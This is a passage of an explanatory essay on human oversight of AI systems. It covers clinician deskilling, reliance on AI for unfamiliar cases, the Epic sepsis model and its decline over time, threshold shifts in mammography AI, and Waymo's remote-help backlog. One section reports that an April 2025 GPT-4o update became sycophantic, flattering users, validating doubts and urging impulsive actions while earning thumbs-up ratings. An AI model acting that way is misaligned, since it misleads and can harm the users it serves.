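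The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. It compares the *adenoma detection rate* in 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with the rate in 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

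The rate fell 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed when the AI was introduced. Age and sex don't seem to explain the drop, even though the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high for patients aged 60 or over as for younger ones in the analysis reported by HMP Global Learning Network. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73 for colonoscopies after the introduction of AI, and adjusting for factors including age and sex lowered it to 0.69, a slightly larger fall.

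Differences that the researchers did not measure could still have affected the result. Sánchez points to trends over time and seasonal variation, since each period lasted only three months and all the centres were in one country. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Comparing these centres with similar ones that did not introduce AI over the same months would have made the result much more convincing.

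Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less careful when the AI was off, perhaps because they had got used to it pointing things out. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, so a change in habits is at least as plausible. Doctors could correct a habit quickly once they knew about it, but they would need practice to regain a lost skill. The study did not follow them long enough to tell which had happened.

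Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, reports a reassuring signal that doctors learn from using AI in colonoscopy. This is plausible too, since an AI that keeps pointing out small growths could teach a doctor to notice them. AI's effect on skill may depend on whether people make their own judgment before they see its answer.

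While the AI is on and working, some loss of skill may do little harm. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would do harm when the AI is unavailable, or when it fails to recognise an unusual growth and the doctor has to find it unaided. The Polish study only measured how doctors performed when the AI was unavailable and they knew they had no help.

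The reviewers in most of these studies learned their work without AI. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A doctor who has always had AI assistance might never develop some of the skills that the Polish doctors may have lost. Bainbridge argued that people learn this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching may not fill the gap. Simulators can provide practice with rare events, but not with faults that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

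## Do people rely on AI less when a case is unfamiliar?

A reviewer who trusts an AI checker on routine cases could still catch its mistakes on unfamiliar ones, where it is weakest, if she recognized those cases and gave its advice less weight. For example, a doctor who judges unfamiliar cases better than the sepsis alert does would follow the alert for routine patients and her own judgment for the others.

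To rely less on an AI alert when a patient is unfamiliar, a clinician has to notice that the patient is unlike those the alert was trained on, which is hard if she doesn't know what the training data contained. She also has to trust herself more than the alert on that patient. But a patient who seems strange to her may make her less sure of her own judgment, so she might rely on the alert more.

Following the AI less often isn't enough, either. In a yes-or-no task, let a be the AI's accuracy, F the share of its right advice that the reviewer follows, and O the share of its wrong advice that she overrides. Then

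final accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × O

Suppose an AI is right on 55% of unfamiliar yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer follows 80% of its advice regardless of whether it is right. She will be right 53% of the time. If she becomes suspicious and follows only half of its advice, still regardless of whether it is right, her accuracy falls to 50%. Cutting back indiscriminately helps only when the AI is right less than half the time. Otherwise, she has to override wrong advice more often than right advice, which requires some information of her own.

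### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Earlier experiments had mostly found that people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether this was partly because the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, which suits the AI and leaves people little to add.

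The researchers used three datasets. With ICPSR, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and with COMPAS, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. With BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, including surgeon and physician. The researchers trained simple linear models only on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were out-of-distribution. Of the splits they tried, they chose those that lowered the AI's accuracy most.

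For each dataset, 1,296 crowdworkers were divided among six conditions, and each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some had no AI help, some studied the AI's predictions and explanations on practice cases only, and others also saw its predictions while they judged. The table gives the accuracy of people with no help and of the AI alone.

| | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
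|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR (release before trial) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS (professions) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, participants in every condition did worse than the AI alone. On unfamiliar defendants, some groups did slightly better than the AI, but the difference was never statistically significant. On unfamiliar biographies, every group still did significantly worse than the AI.

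The gap between the teams and the AI was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, as the researchers had predicted. But the gap between the AI and people who received no advice also shrank. In the ICPSR task, these people went from 7.5 points behind the AI to 0.9 points ahead, because the AI's accuracy fell by 13 points and theirs by only 5. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that anybody discounted the AI's advice.

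Agreement with the AI is more direct evidence of reliance. For both sets of defendants, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the ICPSR task, participants in all six conditions agreed with significantly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones.

This drop in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people were more cautious about the AI's advice. Liu and colleagues counted agreement whenever a participant and the AI gave the same answer, even if the participant never saw the AI's. The drop also appeared among people who had no AI help, who can't have been discounting its advice. They may have judged young defendants differently from the model. For example, a linear model that has learned from older defendants that risk falls with age will extend that trend to 18-year-olds, whether or not it holds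 for them.

The results for people who did see the AI's predictions are weaker. In the ICPSR task, they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions about younger defendants, which suggests a general loss of trust more than an ability to spot mistakes. In the COMPAS task, overall agreement did not fall significantly in two of the three conditions with live predictions, and agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in only one.

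The biographies produced the opposite pattern. Participants agreed with the AI slightly more on the short, unfamiliar ones, usually by no more than 2 percentage points, even though it was less accurate on them. Those who saw live predictions agreed with about as many wrong predictions as on the long biographies, but with more of the right ones in two of the three conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts make people more confident, and so more willing to overrule an AI that is right. That may be part of the reason, but the short biographies also seem to have been easier for people, who scored 68% on them without help and 64% on the long ones. People who find a case easier will agree with more right predictions even if they don't trust the AI more.

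The researchers also hoped that people would spot bad predictions if they could experiment with the model. Some participants could change a defendant's age with a slider, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. These *interactive explanations* did no better than only highlighting the most important features at improving accuracy or reducing agreement with wrong predictions. In the ICPSR task, people who had the interactive tools throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often. Participants who judged defendants still found the AI's help more useful when they had these tools.

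A pilot study with 15 participants suggests why explanations helped so little. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuitions. One asked why the model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release, and thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues point out that the pattern could be real, since people facing serious charges have more to lose. A reviewer who relies on intuition will reject some surprising predictions that are right and accept some plausible ones that are wrong, however familiar the case is.

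The experiment may also have made unfamiliarity hard to notice. The younger defendants were missing from the AI's training data, but a 22-year-old defendant would not seem unusual to a person. A reviewer might be more wary of a scan showing a very rare disease. The participants were also crowdworkers, and experienced judges might have done better.

### When people rely on the AI more

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse.

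Liu and colleagues say that Chiang and Yin studied people who were aware of the shift. This difference between the experiments is unlikely to explain their opposite results, because knowing about a shift should make people more careful. The task may matter more, since Liu and colleagues used much the same method for two tasks and found that people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar defendants but slightly more on unfamiliar biographies.

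People's confidence in their own judgment could also affect how much they rely on AI. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people get little feedback about a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. A doctor who has seen a sepsis alert match her judgment on hundreds of obvious cases may take this as evidence that it is accurate in general. She will then be most inclined to use it when she feels unsure, which may well be when the patient is unlike those in both her experience and the alert's training data.

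Even people who know that an AI is less reliable on some cases may not adjust enough from one case to the next. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to correct an AI's numerical predictions. Suppose an AI overestimates sales by 2 units in familiar markets and by 20 in unfamiliar ones. Someone who subtracts 8 every time will be 6 units too low in the familiar markets and 12 too high in the unfamiliar ones. The researchers call this *naïve adjusting*. In their experiment, participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases made final predictions 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

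People who saw only unfamiliar cases did much better than those who saw a mixture, so the difficulty seems to lie more in telling the cases apart, or switching between them, than in correcting the AI. Most reviewers have mixed queues, so they probably face the same difficulty. If only one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, they also get very little practice at making the larger correction.

Telling people which cases were unfamiliar helped. On average, a warning on cases outside the range of the training data brought participants 35% closer to the best prediction, an endorsement on cases inside the range brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. The messages also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range. If the 49% improvement applied to the first experiment's figures, people who saw a mixture of cases would still be 24% to 41% further off than people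 who saw only one kind, although the experiments may not be comparable in this way.

These warnings require something other than the reviewer to detect that the case is unfamiliar. A program can easily check whether a patient's age is outside the range of the training data, but it is much harder to check whether a conversation or an X-ray is of a new kind.

### Choosing in advance where to trust the AI

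People can decide beforehand which kinds of case to leave to the AI, instead of deciding how far to trust each verdict. Lai and colleagues call this *conditional delegation* and tested it on the moderation of online comments, where there are too many comments for people to read them all.

Participants searched a collection of comments by keyword, looked at how an AI model judged the results, and picked the keywords for which the model seemed trustworthy. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the model judged it toxic. This is stricter than the keyword filters Reddit moderators already use, which can report every comment containing a listed word, including harmless ones.

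The method raises precision but lowers *coverage*, the number of toxic comments the system finds. Suppose a model flags 200 comments and 100 of them are toxic, for a precision of 50%. If the system reports only the 60 flagged comments that contain a chosen keyword, and 48 of those are toxic, precision rises to 80%. But the other 52 toxic comments that the model flagged go unreported.

Lai and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers write such rules for one of two models, one trained on comments from the same community and the other on different data. In both cases, the rules gave higher precision than the model alone. With the model trained on the same community's comments, the combination also beat ordinary keyword filters. People found areas where the other model was more reliable than usual, but they would still have done better with a keyword filter and no AI.

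The participants had an advantage over a reviewer who judges each case as it comes in, because they could look at many of the model's verdicts on a type of comment before deciding whether to trust the model on that type. A kind of abuse that nobody has posted yet has no verdicts to look at, so the outcome depends on the system's default. In this experiment, the system took no action on comments that fell outside the rules, so a new insult with no listed keyword would have stayed up. Lai and colleagues also mention sending everything outside the trusted areas to a person, which would catch more unfamiliar cases but create far more work.

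### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

The experiments so far gave crowdworkers tasks they had not trained for. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants had to recognise which of ten intensive-care patients were about to have an emergency, using three AI aids that combined recommendations and explanations in different ways.

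Morey and colleagues used *joint activity testing*. They tested people and the AI together on cases that the AI handled well, moderately well or badly, to see how the team's performance changed across that range. A random sample of patients would mostly show how the team does when the AI is right, so they chose cases that would also show what happens when it is wrong.

The nurses performed 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. These figures must be relative changes in some score other than accuracy, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. If the score counts errors, "120% worse" means errors more than doubled. If it measures how much higher nurses rate emergencies than other patients, a 100% loss means they no longer tell the two apart, and a 120% loss means they rate emergencies lower than other patients.

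Bad predictions did more harm than good ones did good, but the AI could still help on average. If every prediction were at one extreme or the other, misleading ones would have to make up about 31% to 41% of the total to cancel the gains. A hospital where AI predictions mislead nurses about one patient in a hundred would therefore see a clear improvement overall. These figures are uncertain because they come from the two ends of a set of only ten patients.

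AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes some patients whom nurses judged easily without AI but the algorithm struggled with. When nurses saw misleading predictions about those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

This is strong evidence against the hopeful hypothesis because the conditions strongly favoured it. The nurses already knew how to judge these patients and only had to ignore the AI, but they didn't, just as the radiologists followed wrong ratings of ordinary mammograms. The researchers say that the nurses did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and that neither a lack of effort nor consciously leaving the work to the AI explains the results. They think the AI changed how nurses reasoned about the patients, though that is harder to establish than the drop in performance.

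The experiment still doesn't show whether people rely on AI less when a case is unfamiliar. A patient can be hard for an algorithm without being unlike its training data. These patients were also routine for the nurses, who might have become either more suspicious of the AI or more dependent on it if a case had seemed strange.

### Telling right advice from wrong

People would not need to recognize which cases are unfamiliar to the AI if they could tell good advice from bad in each case. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how well people do this. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to decide whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The AI based its advice on the photographs and technical details together, and the researchers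 chose the cars so that this advice was correct for 75% of them.

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions. Most of those overrides were mistakes, partly because the AI was usually right. Participants overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. But their final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on what they saw, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of its advice.

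The researchers varied what participants saw alongside the combined verdict. Some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The table compares the plainest display with the fullest.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
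| All three verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. People did not get better at catching its mistakes. They seemed to override wrong advice less often, but the difference across all four displays could be chance (p = 0.22), although the separate verdicts on their own did significantly reduce overriding.

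When the AI's verdict from the photographs matched its verdict from the technical details, showing people both verdicts raised the share of right advice they followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference to what people did. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

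Mishra and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can take agreement between verdicts as reassurance without having any reason to. This could mislead them on unfamiliar cases, because an AI that is consistently wrong about a case would produce verdicts that agree. However, the participants never found out whether they had been right. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people who got feedback could learn to use it.

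Mishra and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, but did not test unfamiliar cars. We can still use their figures to estimate what would happen if the AI did badly on such cars and people went on treating its advice as before. If its accuracy fell to 40%, the formula at the start of this section implies that people would be right 53.4% of the time with the plain display and 52.2% with the fullest one. The fullest display is better only when the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. An organisation that compared the two displays on routine cases would choose the fullest one, and would have no sign that the plain one could do better on unfamiliar cases.

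People might become only slightly more careful when an AI starts to make more mistakes. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* is a simulation based on three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants in total. In those data, reliance on the AI rose only modestly as its accuracy rose, which suggests that it would also fall only modestly if the AI got worse. The estimate is based on nine data points, and the simulation leaves out time pressure and teamwork, either of which could change how much nurses rely on AI on a real ward.

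## Where has this happened in deployed systems?

Unlike researchers running an experiment, an organisation that runs a check usually doesn't know which cases are unfamiliar or what the right answers are. As a result, well-documented failures are scarce, and most have more than one plausible explanation. The failures below involve a hospital alert, software that reads mammograms, OpenAI's checks on a new version of ChatGPT, and driverless cars that ask people for help. The mammogram systems processed real screening images but did not influence anyone's care.

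### The Epic sepsis alert

The figures for the sepsis alert in earlier sections were invented, but in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off alerts from a real product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies software to more than half of US hospitals. The model uses the hospital's electronic records to compute a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital sets its own threshold for alerts.

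Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, and guessing scores 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its recall was therefore 33%, its false positive rate about 17% and its precision 12%. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the study appeared.

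University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on patients new to it and also changed what counted as a correct prediction. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use, and they ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

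The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. An antibiotic order is a good sign that a patient has an infection, but it's no use as a warning to the doctor who has just placed it. The model may therefore have relied partly on a shortcut. If so, it was of little use as an early warning from the start, and unfamiliar patients were only part of the problem.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the alert on. It said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false positives for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false positives, but the model would have missed at least as many septic patients. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

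Epic added that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is 7% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, the same percentage Jercich reports from the study for septic patients whom clinicians had missed and the alert caught. The two sides seem to have agreed on the benefit but disagreed about whether it justified alerts on some 6,900 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of the 183 patients.

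They also disagreed about what sepsis is. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes give an imprecise definition that means little to patients or hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing staff the scores. Its AUROC was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with the international consensus definition, and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. That spread of 0.09 is substantial, but smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

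#### Sicker hospitals and the first wave of COVID-19

The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. These patients would then be harder for the model to assess, but not necessarily unfamiliar to it. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of the three factors.

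*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after hospitals' first case of COVID-19, then a new disease. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. At Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

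Some of the rise came from a drop in the number of patients, which fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals cancelled elective surgery. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But the total number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363, so more patients must have triggered the alert than before.

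Wong and colleagues did not measure whether these alerts were right. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. Even then, the researchers point out, hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, and that response might not suit a patient with a virus. The nurses had more alerts than they could usefully deal with, whether or not the model had become less accurate.

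#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can now tune the model on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. All four had tuned the new version first.

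| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when recall is 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site. But one site needed a threshold score of 14 to reach 60% recall and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, Epic said 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

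The researchers also had to leave out some patients with sepsis, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new model's scores during a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At each site, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count. If we count these patients as missed, recall falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%. That may overstate the harm. The study's definition of sepsis includes only patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so doctors may already have suspected an infection in many of them.

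The same definition leaves out patients with sepsis who were never treated for it. If the model and the doctors both missed an unusual form of sepsis, the patient would be counted as not having sepsis, and the model's result would be counted as correct.

High AUROCs can also reflect a large number of easy cases. In 68% of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study, the patient went home from the emergency department. A patient with a sprained ankle, for example, is easy to rank below one with sepsis. With the consensus definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department.

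A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure indicates how well the alert picks out patients at some point in their stay, and the second indicates how far a nurse can rely on a single score.

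### How a sepsis model can decay

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study used data from the period just after each site had tuned the new model, so it couldn't show how well the model would work years later. In *AI Gone Astray*, from a project by MIT and the news organisation STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied how a model's performance changes over time. They didn't have access to Epic's model, so they built their own models from the types of information it uses. Their data came from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

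They trained the two models on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on other patients from those years and on patients from later years. One was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's hourly readings in order, and the other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings. The table gives each model's AUROC with and without the diagnosis codes that record a patient's chronic illnesses.

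| | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the last period, the neural network that used diagnosis codes was little better than guessing. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from ICD-9, an international list of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. The model had learned only the old codes, so its inputs no longer showed whether a patient had diabetes, heart failure or any of seven other conditions.

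Removing the codes prevented most of the neural network's decline but did not help the logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 either way. Epic's first version was also a form of logistic regression, so the logistic regression's fall from 0.706 to 0.626 is probably a better guide to what could have happened to it than the neural network's fall from 0.729 to 0.525. It is still only a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues did not test Epic's product or account for hospitals retraining their models.

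Something besides the codes must also have changed. Doctors took fewer samples for microbiology tests during patients' first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order such tests, so a change in their habits can change which answers count as correct even if patients' illnesses stay the same. Clinicians the researchers interviewed thought the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and its practices.

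An ordinary validation would not have revealed any of this. When the researchers pooled all the years and split the patients at random into training and test sets, the neural network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. From those figures, a developer would have seen little benefit in including the codes and no reason to worry about them.

### Breast-screening AI and the machines that feed it

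Mammogram-reading systems score each set of images, and a woman whose score passes a threshold gets called back for more tests. Screening services call the share of women called back the "recall rate", but the term *call-back rate* avoids confusion with the earlier sense of recall.

In Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 stored sets of mammograms that the NHS Grampian screening service had taken between 2016 and 2019. The developer had trained and tested the system on images from several manufacturers' machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine the service used. At the developer's preset threshold, the system would have called back 48% of the women, whereas the service had called back 5%. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for those machines.

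The developer then set a new threshold from local images, and a second problem appeared. The monthly call-back rate later jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%, at a different time on each of four machines. From the information stored with the images, the researchers found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software.

This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because the AI system hadn't changed and the mix of women attending was unlikely to change at each machine just as its software did. The human first readers' call-back rates also stayed in much the same range. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) say in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, the system's call-back rate fell to 13%, and it flagged 91%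 of the cancers that screening had found.

A wrong threshold can also make a system miss cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial system on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the system flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines but 5% of those from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens images.

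Using separate thresholds reduced the number of missed cancers on the Philips images only from 12 to 8. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same mammograms they tested them on, which tends to make the results look better than they are. The number of cancers is small, but it seems that the system both used an unsuitable threshold for the Philips images and had trouble ranking them.

#### A live trial in London

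*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a system running in real time. The researchers first validated Google's mammography AI on stored images from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The AI caught 54% of cancers, including ones that surfaced up to 39 months later, and cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer. The first human reader caught 44% and cleared 95.2%.

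In 2023 the researchers connected the system to 12 screening sites in London, where it read 9,266 cases without affecting any decisions. They had set its thresholds using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they found it was calling back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

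The system's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old images and the new ones, so the problem again seems to have been the threshold rather than the ranking. But the trial included only 73 cancers, too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra call-backs to a distribution shift between 2016 and 2023. Newer equipment may have contributed, since in the stored images the system had called back 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. The mix of women also varied a lot from week to week, and the trial did not separate these causes.

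Local tuning is now part of preparing such systems for use. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, one developer uses 10,000 cases from each screening centre to set its threshold before clinical use. That should account for differences between centres, but a software upgrade could make the threshold wrong again. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the software that controls image acquisition. Some centres used their own image-processing settings.

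### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The check in this case was the company's review of the update before release, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model to judge how it behaved. Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. OpenAI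 had reviewed earlier updates in a similar way, including five major ones since May 2024.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

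The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

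The reviewers already knew about sycophancy, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discouraged it. But no earlier model had been this sycophantic, and the release process had no measure that would show the difference. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that wins approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the test.

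OpenAI says the release was the wrong call. How much weight the testers' warning deserved at the time depends on how often testers feel that an update is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it, which we don't know. If they say so about most updates, their warning was weak evidence, and a rule to stop every such release would block many good ones. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test looks good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

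### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis cross most junctions without human help, but they can request confirmation of a decision from remote staff. When a traffic light has no power, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and occasionally requests confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these requests out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

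On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

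The cars had a procedure for a single dark traffic signal, but they were not used to so many at once. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait half an hour. This happens even if every request is sensible and every answer is correct. Sending doubtful cases to a person works well when they arrive independently, but one event can cause a whole fleet to send requests at the same time.

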